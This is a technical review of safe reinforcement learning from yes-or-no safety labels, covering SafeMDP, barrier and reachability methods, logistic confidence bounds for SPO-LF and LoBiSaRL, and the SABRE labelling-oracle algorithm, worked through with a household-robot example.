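Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover crossing a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, using real terrain data. Trying to climb a slope steeper than 30 degrees could damage the rover, so safety depended on the difference in height between neighbouring squares. The rover measured heights with an error of about 7.5 centimetres. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and took no unsafe actions. An agent that explored at random attempted an unsafe action.

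The rover experiment's settings were much less cautious than the proof requires. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which gives intervals of about 1.4 standard deviations on each side. For 525 readings and δ = 0.05, the formula in their theorem would put β above a million, widening the intervals to more than 1,000 standard deviations on each side. They also judged new states directly from the Gaussian process's intervals, without the fourth step's distance rule, and partly made up for this by treating slopes above 25 degrees as unsafe. The experiment therefore supports the method as a practical approach, but it doesn't test the theorem's guarantee.

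Numeric readings are not always enough either. Wachi and colleagues note in the SPO-LF paper that a car's safety in traffic can change abruptly when a pedestrian or another vehicle is present. A reading of the current state then reveals little about the next one, because L would have to be very large. SPO-LF therefore lets the agent use its sensors to observe the features of nearby states before it enters them.

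A Gaussian process seems to have worked with yes-or-no labels in one experiment, where the agent was allowed some unsafe actions. In 2023, Wachi and colleagues fitted one to the 0-or-1 labels of two Safety Gym tasks, where 1 means unsafe. Their agent stayed within its limit in every training episode, but the limit was a total of 20 per episode. If the labels are not discounted, their rule permits any action until the agent has taken 20 unsafe ones. After that, the agent can use an emergency stop that ends the episode. The Gaussian process could therefore learn from unsafe examples, which an agent allowed no unsafe actions would never collect.

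### Measuring the distance to danger

Control engineers often describe safety with a signed distance v(s), which is the distance from state s to the boundary of the unsafe set, with a minus sign if s is unsafe. Two families of methods use this function to keep a system away from unsafe states.

A *control barrier function* limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. In its usual form, the rule is

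dv/dt ≥ −αv

where dv/dt is the rate at which the signed distance changes over time and α is a positive constant. If the robot rolls straight towards the stairs, v shrinks at the robot's speed, so its speed must be at most αv. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may travel at 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, but only at 10 centimetres per second when it is 20 centimetres away. It slows down as it approaches and never goes over.

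If an indicator that is 1 in safe states and 0 in unsafe ones replaces the signed distance, its slope is zero everywhere on the safe side, so dv/dt is zero however fast the robot moves. The rule becomes 0 ≥ −α, which is always true, so it allows the robot to roll towards the stairs at full speed. At the edge, the indicator jumps and has no slope. Some versions of the rule work in discrete steps and check the value of the next state. These would detect the edge from one step away, which may be too late for a robot that needs time to brake.

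*Reachability* methods take braking into account. For each starting state, they compute the smallest signed distance that will occur along the way if the system does everything it can to stay safe:

V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over time of v(sₜ)

If the robot needs 30 centimetres to stop, V is 20 centimetres when the robot is 50 centimetres from the edge. When it is 20 centimetres away, V is −10 centimetres, so the robot can no longer avoid going over.

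An indicator causes fewer problems in this case. If the dynamics are known and there are finitely many states with known labels, a computer can work backwards to find every state from which the system can stay safe. V is then 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. But V no longer shows how far a state is from being unsafe, which matters when there are too many states to list and a neural network has to approximate V. If V is a signed distance and the network's error is always below 5 centimetres, every state with an estimated V above 5 centimetres is safe. An indicator doesn't allow such a margin, because a continuous approximation of a jump from 1 to 0 must be off by at least ½ near the jump.

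Designers can also fit a smooth barrier function to labels by training it to be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and to satisfy the rule for dv/dt. This requires labels from both sides of the boundary, and the function's shape between labelled states comes from the designer's choice of model.

In their basic form, both families assume the designer already knows where the unsafe states are, so the signed distance is part of the problem description rather than feedback the agent receives. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for both control methods and reinforcement learning, can provide the dynamics and constraints as symbolic formulas. A method can differentiate these formulas, which it can't usefully do with a yes-or-no label.

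### Where the assumption comes from

Much of this research began with machines whose sensors already measure something related to danger, such as height, speed or distance. Engineers have little reason to reduce these readings to yes-or-no labels, especially when the machine needs them to judge whether the ground ahead is safe.

SafeMDP takes its numeric readings and confidence intervals from an algorithm for safe Bayesian optimisation, a field that looks for the maximum of an unknown function using noisy numeric measurements. In one application, engineers tuned the controller of a quadrotor drone without trying settings that performed too badly. Turchetta and colleagues adapted the algorithm to an agent that has to travel from one state to the next.

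The result behind SafeMDP's intervals is more general than its usual application, because it requires only that the noise be bounded and average out to zero. A random label meets this condition if we treat it as a noisy reading of p(s), the probability that the label in state s is "safe". The fourth step can then work, as long as p changes gradually between states.

But the guarantee becomes weaker. Suppose a state counts as safe when p is at least 0.95. By the rule of three, 150 "safe" labels in a row at one spot would put p above about 0.98 there. If p can fall by at most 0.1 per metre, those labels also certify every state within 30 centimetres. The robot could stay in certified states and still have an accident on one visit in twenty. A stricter threshold would require many more labels for each step forward.

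A recent algorithm by Vignola and colleagues needs numeric measurements of where each action led, but no safety readings. It treats the cost function as known, learns the dynamics from those measurements, and keeps expected total cost within budget throughout learning. The cost function can be a yes-or-no indicator because the proof assumes normally distributed noise in the dynamics. With such noise, the probability that the robot goes over the edge changes gradually with the point it aims for, even though the cost itself jumps.

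The LoBiSaRL paper's claim is therefore too broad. Methods that guarantee no unsafe actions during learning typically assume numeric safety feedback, because they have to extrapolate from states known to be safe. This assumption is much less common among methods that limit expected cost, including the most widely used ones, which researchers routinely train and test on costs of 0 or 1.

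## How can safety be predicted from yes-or-no labels with a logistic model?

If a learner assumes that the probability of the label "safe" changes smoothly with features it can measure, it can use yes-or-no labels to estimate that probability for actions it has never tried. The usual choice is a logistic model, a type of generalized linear model (GLM). The learner can also work out how wrong each estimate might be and avoid any action whose probability of being labeled safe might be too low.

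### From features to a probability

The model is

P(safe) = μ(⟨φ(s, a), w⟩), where μ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The features φ(s, a) are d numbers that describe action a in state s. The learner is given the features but not the weights w, one per feature. The score ⟨φ, w⟩ is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The logistic curve μ turns this score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73%, 3 becomes 95% and 5 becomes 99.3%. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so raising the score from 5 to 6 adds less than half a percentage point.

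The learner estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the labels it received most probable. It solves

Σⱼ (yⱼ − μ(⟨φⱼ, w⟩)) φⱼ = 0

where φⱼ holds the features of the j-th action tried, and yⱼ is 1 if its label was "safe" and 0 if not. Each bracket is the gap between a label and the model's prediction, and the equation requires these gaps to cancel out for every feature. Call the solution ŵ.

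The accuracy of ŵ depends on which actions the learner has tried. The design matrix W = Σⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ keeps track of this, because it grows in the directions where the features were large. For a new action, Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, bound the error in the score. In the form that the LoBiSaRL paper uses, with probability at least 1 − δ,

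|⟨φ, w⟩ − ⟨φ, ŵ⟩| ≤ β √(φᵀW⁻¹φ), where β = (3σ/ξ) √ln(3/δ)

The square root is the length of φ in the norm of W⁻¹. It is large when φ points in a direction the learner has seldom tried. The constant σ describes the noise, and σ = ½ always works for labels of 0 and 1. The constant ξ is the smallest slope of the curve over all features of length up to 1 and all weights within distance 1 of the true weights. A flatter curve makes ξ smaller and the margin of error wider.

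The learner chooses actions pessimistically, taking one only if ⟨φ, ŵ⟩ − β√(φᵀW⁻¹φ) ≥ z, where z is the score that corresponds to the required probability of safety.

### A robot that bumps into furniture

Suppose the vacuuming robot uses two features, the amount of open floor around it and the brightness of the room, and "unsafe" means only bumping into furniture. Its owner accepts a bump on up to 30% of moves, so the required score is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85.

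The robot has made 10,000 moves on open floor in the dark, with features (1, 0), and 7,311 of them were safe. It has also made 10,000 moves in a bright but cramped corner, with features (0, 1), and 6,225 of those were safe. Each kind of move involves only one feature, so the likelihood equation splits into two equations. The first, 7,311 = 10,000 × μ(w₁), gives w₁ = 1, and the second, 6,225 = 10,000 × μ(w₂), gives w₂ = 0.5. Both diagonal entries of the matrix W are 10,000, and its other entries are zero.

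The robot now considers a new kind of move in a fairly open and bright room, with features (0.8, 0.6). The estimated score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, which means a 75% chance of safety. The square root in the error bound is √(0.64/10,000 + 0.36/10,000) = 0.01. If the true weights have length √2, the maximum in the LoBiSaRL paper for two features, then ξ is about 0.075, and β is about 40 for δ = 0.05. The error bound is then about 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. The true score could therefore be as low as 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, which means a 67% chance of safety, so the robot must not make the move.

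The robot would need about 25,000 moves of each kind before it was allowed to make this move. Both kinds matter, because if it had made only 100 moves in the bright corner, its margin of error would be 2.4 instead of 0.4.

The standard large-sample formula would give a margin of about 0.04 for the same 20,000 labels. The bound is nine times wider mainly because it uses the slope at the curve's flattest point for the whole curve.

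### SPO-LF: looking before moving

SPO-LF, by Wachi and colleagues, applies this model to the features that an agent's sensors pick up from nearby states. The agent knows the deterministic dynamics and a starting set of safe states. At each step:

1. The agent takes noisy readings of the reward and the safety value of its current state. Its sensors also show the features of all states in range.
2. It fits one GLM to the rewards and another to the safety values, and computes upper and lower bounds for each state. A state whose features it has not yet seen gets a lower safety bound of zero.
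3. A state counts as safe if its lower bound is at least the threshold h and the agent can get there and back through safe states.
4. Among the safe states one move away, the agent goes to the one with the best prospects, using the upper bounds on reward.
5. If the most promising state one move away does not yet count as safe, the agent first visits safe states with unfamiliar features, to improve its model.

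Without the last step, the agent often got stuck in places with little reward, waiting for a better state that it wasn't allowed to enter. SPO-LF also needs less exploration than SNO-MDP, which learns about safety first and reward afterwards. Its safety and reward models use the same features, so each visit improves both.

Wachi and colleagues first tested SPO-LF in MiniGrid, a simulator of simple grid worlds, using a 25-by-25 grid with five random features per square. The agent could see a 7-by-7 area in front of it and received 10 samples of features with their safety values before starting. SPO-LF learned a near-optimal policy faster than methods that map out the safe region first, though more slowly than an agent that ignored safety. It took no unsafe actions, compared with an average of 3.4 for the agent that ignored safety and 49 for an agent that moved at random.

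The second test used Safety Gym, with a goal and several hazards placed at random. Wachi and colleagues divided the area into a 50-by-50 grid, used lidar distances as features, and gave every agent 40 samples in advance. Over 200 runs, SPO-LF again took no unsafe actions and collected reward about as efficiently as CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. Those three methods did take unsafe actions, but they are designed only to keep average cost within a limit, and they aren't given in advance where each move leads.

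In both experiments the agent received noisy numbers instead of yes-or-no labels, so neither shows that SPO-LF can stay safe with such labels. The grid-world test also used a straight line, μ(x) = x, instead of the logistic curve. The logistic curve must meet a further condition that a straight line meets automatically.

### How many labels the bound requires

The error bound of Li and colleagues holds only if

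λ_min(W) ≥ 512 σ² M² ξ⁻⁴ (d² + ln(1/δ))

where λ_min(W), the smallest eigenvalue of W, measures how much data the learner has in the direction it has explored least. M is the largest size of the curve's second derivative, which is zero for a straight line. The condition ensures that ŵ lands close to the true weights, where ξ is a valid lower limit on the slope. SPO-LF's safety theorem makes the same assumption.

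In the furniture example, λ_min(W) is 10,000. The following calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, shows how much the condition demands there. With d = 2, δ = 0.05, σ = ½ and weights of length √2, ξ is 0.0754. For the logistic curve M is 1/(6√3), so M² = 1/108. The right-hand side is then

512 × ¼ × 1/108 × 31,000 × 7.0 ≈ 257,000

Each label adds at most 1 to the sum of the two eigenvalues, so the smaller eigenvalue is at most half the number of labels. The robot would therefore need at least 514,000 labels before the bound applied. With the simpler value M = ¼, which Li and colleagues suggest, this minimum rises to about 3.5 million.

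These weights also can't describe a very safe action. Their highest possible score is √2, which corresponds to an 80% chance of safety. Longer weights allow safer actions, but they extend into flatter parts of the curve:

| Highest P(safe) in the model | ξ | Smallest eigenvalue required | Labels required, at least | Expected "unsafe" labels among them, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.075 | 257,000 | 514,000 | 100,000 |
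| 95% | 0.019 | 69 million | 138 million | 7 million |
| 99% | 0.0037 | 45 billion | 90 billion | 900 million |

The last column follows from the model, in which even the safest action has some chance of an "unsafe" label. A robot that collected these labels by acting would have an enormous number of accidents before its safety guarantee took effect.

Wachi and colleagues recognise in the SPO-LF paper that meeting the condition is itself a safety problem. They suggest either giving the agent data in advance, typically a small amount, or keeping it inside a large initial safe set until the condition holds. A small amount is not enough for yes-or-no labels, because two features would require about 11,000 labels even if all the true weights were zero, which puts the whole model on the steepest part of the curve. Using the initial set causes a different problem for the logistic model, described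 below, if those states are known to be safe because their labels are always "safe". LoBiSaRL relies on the same bound, but its version of the result leaves out the eigenvalue condition.

Li and colleagues' proof of the bound also assumes that the labels are independent once the features are given. An agent breaks this assumption when it uses earlier labels to decide what to try next, so for their own simplest algorithm they use a different argument that allows such choices.

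### When every label is "safe"

Suppose all the labels so far are "safe", and some direction b satisfies ⟨φⱼ, b⟩ > 0 for every action's feature vector φⱼ. Then b separates the features from the origin. Such a direction often exists. In most regression models, one feature always equals 1, and b can be the unit vector for that feature.

The likelihood equation then has no solution. Every yⱼ is 1, so the equation becomes Σⱼ (1 − μ(⟨φⱼ, w⟩)) φⱼ = 0. Taking the product of both sides with b gives

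Σⱼ (1 − μ(⟨φⱼ, w⟩)) ⟨φⱼ, b⟩ = 0

But the logistic curve never reaches 1, so every term on the left is positive and their sum can't be zero. Moving the weights further in the direction of b always makes the labels more probable. The likelihood approaches 1 without reaching it, so there is no ŵ on which to centre an error bound.

The logistic estimate is also infinite with mixed labels if a flat boundary through the origin separates all the "safe" features from all the "unsafe" ones. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) calls this a well-known phenomenon. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) credits Albert and Anderson with proving in 1984 that a logistic estimate is infinite exactly when the data are separated, with separation defined slightly more broadly. The 2023 paper also finds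 infinite estimates for a related model with about 5.5 million observations, so more data does not always prevent them.

A logistic model works best when an owner may label the same move differently on different occasions, because no finite weights correctly describe the labels of an owner who always judges the same move the same way.

### Confidence sets since 2020

Most of the progress on these problems comes from research on logistic bandits. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses one action at a time, and its choice does not affect the next situation. The feedback is often whether a user clicked on something. Researchers in this area want to maximise reward, and they also need a set of weights that probably contains the true ones. A learner seeking reward acts as if the most favourable weights in the set were true, but a cautious learner can use the same set and assume the least favourable.

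The old condition requires so many labels mostly because of how the bound was proved. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits* (Jun, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls it a "burn-in" condition and replaces it with a much weaker one. With the two kinds of moves in the furniture example, the new condition requires 52 labels of each kind, or 104 in all, instead of 514,000. For a model that allows 99% safety, it requires about 1,650 instead of 90 billion. On average, about eight of the labels for the safest kind of move would still be "unsafe". The new bound also requires the learner to choose all its actions before seeing any labels, so it suits a data set collected in advance but not an agent that learns as it goes.

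Other methods allow the learner to adapt. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty for a long weight vector from the log-likelihood, which ensures that it always has exactly one maximum. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2023) caps the vector's length at a known limit S. Either change gives the learner a finite estimate even if every label is "safe".

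The same three researchers simplified and tightened their method a year later. For n labels, Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, keep every w of length at most S that satisfies

loss(w) − loss(ŵ) ≤ ln(1/δ) + d ln(2eSL/d), where L = (1 + S/2) n

The loss is the negative log-likelihood, and the formula applies once there are more than a few labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence set contains the true weights at all times, however the learner chooses its actions. The guarantee requires no eigenvalue condition or start-up phase.

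In the furniture example, with S = √2, the right-hand side is about 26.6. The margin of error on the new move's score falls from 0.4 to about 0.16, so the lowest plausible chance that the move is safe is 72%. The robot may now make the move with the same 20,000 labels that were too few before.

In *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis*, Clerico, Flynn and colleagues (2025) show why such sets can remain valid when choices depend on earlier labels. Their argument uses a forecaster who states a probability for each label before seeing it. However the forecaster uses past labels, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that the forecasts ever make the labels 20 times as probable as the true weights do. Weights that make the labels much less probable than a good forecaster does are therefore probably wrong. The framework recovers the earlier confidence sets, including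 those of Lee and colleagues, as special cases.

*Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited* (2026) still relies on a start-up phase to analyse Thompson sampling, a popular randomised method. For bandits with a fixed number of options, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√dT) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions*, remove both the start-up phase and the requirement that the features vary in every direction. But the main term of their bound on lost reward again contains a factor that grows as the curve gets flatter.

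### What better confidence sets cannot fix

The flat ends of the logistic curve matter more to a cautious learner than to one looking for reward. Where the curve is flat, a wrong score hardly changes the expected reward, and Faury and colleagues use this to confine the effect of flatness to a minor term of their bound. But a cautious learner deliberately chooses very safe actions, which lie at the flat end because they almost always get the same label. Jun and colleagues prove that, for some problems, any method needs more labels as the curve gets flatter. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026), which studies yes-or-no feedback on parts of an episode, still has a term in its bound that grows exponentially with the length of each part, and attributes this term to the shape of the curve.

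Some recent guarantees rely on the assumption that probabilities stay away from the flat ends of the logistic curve. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) applies the confidence set of Faury and colleagues to safe classification in a setting where the curve's slope is at least 1/6, so all probabilities lie between about 21% and 79%. Chen and colleagues, whose agent learns from people's judgments of whole episodes, also assume that the probability of each answer stays away from 0 and 1.

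A better confidence set also can't make up for information missing from the labels. Suppose the robot has made 1,000 moves on open floor in the dark, all of them safe, and the limit on the length of its weights is S = 5. The 2024 set of Lee and colleagues guarantees a 97% chance of safety for another move of that kind, but only 64% for a move in the fairly open, fairly bright room. The robot has never moved in the light, so its labels contain no information about the second weight. That weight could be low, for example because bright light dazzles the camera, and only S limits how low. With S = 10, the guarantee for the bright room drops to 6%.

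## What does asking an expert for labels between episodes make possible?

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that, without further assumptions, an agent can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once. SABRE adds the assumption that there is a labelling oracle, a person or program that can label actions the agent hasn't taken.

Bennett and colleagues published the method at the AISTATS conference in 2023. They prove that the agent never takes an unsafe action and that it probably learns a policy close to the best safe one. The proof relies on strict assumptions, and a single wrong label can invalidate it.

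### What SABRE assumes

SABRE has five premises:

1. Between episodes, the agent may ask the oracle about any action in any state it has visited, as often as it likes.
2. The oracle's labels are always correct.
3. The agent has a class F of candidate safety functions, which contains the true one and has a finite VC dimension.
4. The agent has a known safe policy, such as staying put, ending the run or handing control to an expert.
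5. The agent has an off-the-shelf learning algorithm that accepts any reward function and any set of policies. With high probability, the algorithm finds a near-best policy in that set, and it never follows a policy outside it.

The first premise excludes unvisited states because a state is often something like a camera image, and the agent can't ask about an image it has never received. The owner doesn't have to watch the robot work and can answer its questions in the evening.

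The fifth premise is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a designer can put a filter between an ordinary learning algorithm and the robot. Whenever the algorithm picks an action that is not yet certain to be safe, the filter substitutes the known safe policy's action. The algorithm then learns as usual, in a slightly different MDP where some actions have the same effect as staying put.

### One round by hand

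Suppose the robot has a sensor that measures how far the floor drops just ahead of it. Each candidate safety function is a rule of the form "forward is safe if the drop is less than θ centimetres", and the true θ is 6. Turning and staying put are always safe. The owner has already labelled a 1-centimetre drop "safe" and the 20-centimetre drop at the top of the stairs "unsafe". The region of disagreement for "forward" is therefore every state with a drop between 1 and 20 centimetres.

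One round of SABRE then goes as follows:

1. The set of policies certain to be safe contains those that roll forward only over drops of up to 1 centimetre.
2. SABRE replaces the reward for cleaning with a reward of 1 for every step in the region of disagreement. Within the safe set, the learning algorithm looks for a policy that collects as much of this reward as possible. Such a policy drives up to uncertain drops and waits there.
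3. The robot follows this policy for a batch of episodes. It finds the edge of a thick rug (2 centimetres), a door sill (4 centimetres) and a step down into the living room (12 centimetres), and crosses none of them.
4. Between episodes, the robot asks whether "forward" would have been safe in each place. The owner answers "safe", "safe" and "unsafe".

The region of disagreement has shrunk to drops between 4 and 12 centimetres. The robot has also learned, without falling, that the living-room step is unsafe.

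The basic algorithm asks all three questions. Bennett and colleagues' experiment used a version that updates after each answer, so it could skip the rug if it asked about the door sill first.

SABRE repeats these rounds in an inner loop, and each new exploration reward covers only what is still uncertain. The set of allowed policies stays fixed during this loop, so the robot is still not allowed to cross the door sill. An outer loop then recomputes the set and starts a new epoch, in which the robot may cross the sill and look for uncertain drops in the next room. After the last epoch, SABRE restores the cleaning reward and runs the learning algorithm once more within the safe set.

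The oracle also lets the robot get started. If the robot has no labels and its only known safe policy is to stay put, it can still ask whether "forward" would be safe from where it stands. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) describes a case in which a learner that gets safety feedback only on its own actions never gets started. Its only known safe action has the same safety value under every candidate, so taking it reveals nothing, even with numeric feedback.

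### How much exploration is enough?

The robot doesn't have to settle every question about safety. Let U be the highest probability, under any policy that is in fact safe, that a run reaches a state where the safety of some action is still uncertain. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, then

reward lost through uncertainty about safety ≤ T × U

To see why, take the best safe policy and change it to follow the known safe policy whenever it reaches an uncertain state. The changed policy is certain to be safe, and it differs from the original only in runs that reach such a state. At most a fraction U of runs do, and each loses at most T in reward. With T = 50 steps and U = 1/1,000, the robot loses at most 0.05 per run on average, which is a twentieth of the maximum reward for one step.

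SABRE's proof uses T epochs to make U small. At first, the robot may only be able to stay at its starting point. The first epoch settles nearly all questions about the first action of a run. In the second epoch, the robot can use those answers to reach the states where it takes its second action, and so on.

Within an epoch, each round at least halves the chance that the policy it used reaches an uncertain state, unless that chance is already negligible. But a policy that explores only the kitchen doesn't reduce uncertainty about the bedroom. The number of rounds therefore depends on the *policy-cover dimension*, K, which is the smallest number such that any set of safe policies contains K policies that cover the rest. K policies cover the rest if, for any region of states, the fractions of time they spend there add up to at least the fraction that any other policy in the set spends there.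 If there are S states, K is at most S, because for each state we can pick the policy that visits it most.

The number of labels depends on the *disagreement coefficient*, C. SABRE borrows this part of its theory from CAL, an active-learning algorithm from 1994 that asks for a label only when the remaining candidates disagree. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes the coefficient as a measure of how much is still ambiguous among candidates with an error of at most r, relative to r:

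C = the largest value, over all r > 0, of P(s is in DIS(B(r))) / r

B(r) is the set of candidates that differ from the true safety function in at most a fraction r of the states a policy reaches at a given step. DIS(B(r)) is the region where those candidates disagree. A smaller disagreement coefficient suggests that labels can narrow down the candidates efficiently, according to *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026).

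In the drop sensor example, suppose the drops the robot meets are spread evenly over the sensor's range. A candidate that is wrong in at most 1% of states has a threshold within 1% of the range on either side of the true one. These candidates disagree in 2% of states, so C = 2.

C can be infinite even for a simple class. Suppose each candidate labels one strip of a hallway as hazardous, as if a cord lay there. The strip can be anywhere and have any width, including zero, and the hallway is actually clear. A candidate whose strip covers a fraction r of the hallway is wrong only on that strip. However small r is, such strips can lie anywhere, so the candidates disagree about the whole hallway. The ratio of the fraction in dispute to the fraction each candidate gets wrong is 1/r, which has no upper limit as r shrinks.

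More labels would not help, because a narrow enough strip always fits between the spots the owner has labelled safe. Bennett and colleagues prove a second version of their theorem that covers some cases where the coefficient is infinite. It doesn't cover the hallway, because it requires the fraction of states in dispute to shrink to zero along with r, and in the hallway that fraction stays at 1. If the designer can rule out strips narrower than 1% of the hallway, C drops to 100.

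### The theorem

Under these premises, and if K and C are finite, SABRE returns a policy within ε of the best safe policy with probability at least 1 − δ. Let A be the number of actions, v the VC dimension of F, and n(ε, δ) the number of episodes the learning algorithm needs by itself. Ignoring other logarithmic factors, SABRE needs at most on the order of

episodes: T⁴ K C² v log(1/δ) / ε + T K n(ε/T², δ)

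labels: A T² K C² v log(1/ε) log(1/δ)

The limit on labels also holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In Bennett and colleagues' notation, where H is the horizon, the limit on episodes grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε, and the limit on labels at least as fast as H² log(1/ε). Halving ε at least doubles the limit on episodes but adds only a fixed amount to the limit on labels. This helps when the oracle is a human, because a person's time usually costs more than the robot's.

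The limit on episodes is usually much higher than T⁴/ε, because the learning algorithm must find a new exploration policy in every round, to within ε/T² of the best. Bennett and colleagues work out the total for three kinds of task:

| Kind of task | K is at most | Learning algorithm | Episodes grow as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite number of states | The number of states | UCB-VI | T⁸/ε² |
| Rich observations, such as images, that each come from one of a few hidden states | The number of hidden states | HOMER | T⁹/ε² |
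| Transitions that pass through a few hidden factors | The number of factors | Rep-UCB | T¹⁰/ε² |

Even in the first case, doubling the horizon multiplies the limit on episodes by 256 and the limit on labels by only 4.

### The experiment

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on one simulated task of the second kind, with 5 steps per episode, 4 actions and 21 hidden states. The agent saw a scrambled, noisy set of numbers instead of the hidden state, along with safety features for each action. One path through the task gave high rewards but revealed the safety features slowly. Another lost the agent 1 point per step but revealed them quickly. A learner that deliberately explored to find out which actions were safe would therefore take the path that lost points first.

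The candidate safety functions were linear in the features. To check whether an action's safety was still uncertain, SABRE solved two small optimisation problems (linear programs). These gave the highest and lowest scores the action could have under any candidate that fit the labels. If both scores were positive, the action was safe. If they had opposite signs, the robot had to ask the expert for a label.

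SABRE used PPO as its learning algorithm and ran for 7,000 episodes. It spent the first 5,500 exploring to learn which actions were safe, the next 1,000 learning to collect reward and the last 500 following the finished policy. Over five runs, it took no unsafe actions and came close to the best possible return of 2.8. PPO without safety measures reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions during training.

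SABRE needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, or about 70 of 35,000, counting one pair per step.

The experiment shows that the algorithm can work, but only at a very small scale. It also met the two premises that are hardest to satisfy in practice, because a program supplied perfect labels and the true safety function was linear by design. For ε = 0.1 and K = 21, the proof requires about 2,200 rounds in each epoch, but the experiment used one.

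It is also unclear how much the deliberate exploration helped. Bennett and colleagues compared SABRE with a simpler method that always pursues reward, takes only actions known to be safe, and asks about any uncertain states it happens to visit. SABRE found a near-optimal policy sooner, but they describe the simpler method as almost as competitive, even though they designed the task to favour exploring first. They have no comparable guarantee for the simpler method, because nothing ensures that its region of disagreement keeps shrinking.

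### One wrong label

If the owner looks at a dim photo of the 12-centimetre step down into the living room and wrongly answers "safe", SABRE discards every candidate with a threshold of 12 centimetres or less, including the true one. It then treats "forward" as safe for all drops up to 12 centimetres. From the next epoch on, the robot may roll off any step in the house between 6 and 12 centimetres high.

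SABRE will not detect the mistake by asking more questions, because it never asks about drops whose safety it treats as settled. If it updates after each answer, its labels can't contradict one another either, because it asks a question only when each possible answer fits at least one remaining candidate.

If SABRE instead labels a whole batch before updating, wrong answers can contradict each other and eliminate every candidate. Taken literally, the definition of the safe set then includes every policy, because no candidate is left under which a policy could be unsafe. A program would have to detect this case and stop.

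A wrong "unsafe" label is often less serious, but it can also cause an accident. If the owner calls the 4-centimetre door sill unsafe, the robot only cleans less, because it never enters the next room. But suppose every candidate includes exactly one 10-centimetre-wide cord somewhere in a hallway. If the owner wrongly labels a clear spot "unsafe", SABRE treats that spot as part of the cord and everything more than 10 centimetres away as safe. The robot can then drive over the real cord.

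An owner who gets 1% of labels wrong has about a 50% chance of making at least one mistake in 70 answers. Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer would reduce this to about 2% if their errors are independent. A majority vote wouldn't help if all three judged the same misleading photo.

### Methods that tolerate noise

Active learning has long had algorithms for noisy labels. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) explains that A², a robust relative of CAL, estimates a range for each candidate's error rate and rejects a candidate only if the low end of its range is above the high end of some other candidate's. If A² rejected candidates over a single label, it could reject the best one. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents an efficient algorithm that keeps exponential savings in labels without assuming that noise is low.

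These guarantees limit how often the final classifier is wrong, which is not enough for SABRE, because a robot using a classifier that is right in 99% of states still can't identify the 1% where the classifier is wrong.

Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm trains a forecaster on the noisy feedback and keeps every candidate safety function whose predictions have a small enough total squared difference from the forecasts. A single wrong label changes the forecasts only a little, so it doesn't eliminate the true safety function. The learner takes an action only if it is safe under every remaining candidate. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, all its actions are safe.

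The feedback can be yes-or-no labels if the chance of each answer follows a known curve, as in a logistic model. The guarantee still requires an initial set of safe actions and a class of functions that contains the true safety function. It covers a sequence of separate decisions, not reinforcement learning, which Sridharan and Yoo leave to future work.

The method of Chen and colleagues does apply to reinforcement learning, but it limits expected cost rather than ensuring that each action is safe. They tested it on a simulated task with six states and three safety limits. With only eight simulated judges per question, every policy it ran stayed within all three limits. A Lagrangian-style method for the same kind of feedback collected more reward, but 68.9% of its policies broke at least one limit. The simulated judges made errors at exactly the rates the algorithm assumed, so the test doesn't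 show how the method would perform with judges who err in other ways.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested much cruder noise on language-model agents in five small grid worlds. Every few episodes, the model reviewed the warnings it had received and rewrote its safety rules. When half of all safe steps triggered false alarms, its average score on the hidden safety objective dropped by 15%, and by 59% in the worst case. In one world, a false-alarm rate of 5% did more damage than 50%, possibly because the model treated rare false alarms as real but learned to discount frequent ones.

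Gallego added only false alarms, so a warning followed every dangerous step. The results don't show how the agents would cope with missed dangers, which correspond to wrong "safe" labels. The agents also learned by taking dangerous actions, which SABRE never allows.

### When no candidate is right

Better handling of noise doesn't help if the class F leaves out the true safety function. A cord lying flat on the floor causes no drop, so no threshold on the drop sensor can mark it as unsafe. Once the owner has labelled a 1-centimetre drop "safe", the robot treats all level floor as safe, including the parts with cords on them. Even if all the owner's answers are correct, the robot will never ask about a cord.

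A designer can reduce this risk by choosing a larger class, but then fewer actions are certain to be safe. In an extreme case that Bennett and colleagues discuss, a class built from a universal kernel can fit any set of labels, so every unlabelled state stays uncertain however many labels the robot collects. They suggest assuming a minimum margin between safe and unsafe points, which lets the robot generalise from labels again, but this assumption could also be false. For neural networks, they suggest heuristics such as treating an action as safe only if several separately trained networks agree, but they warn that SABRE's guarantee may then no longer hold.

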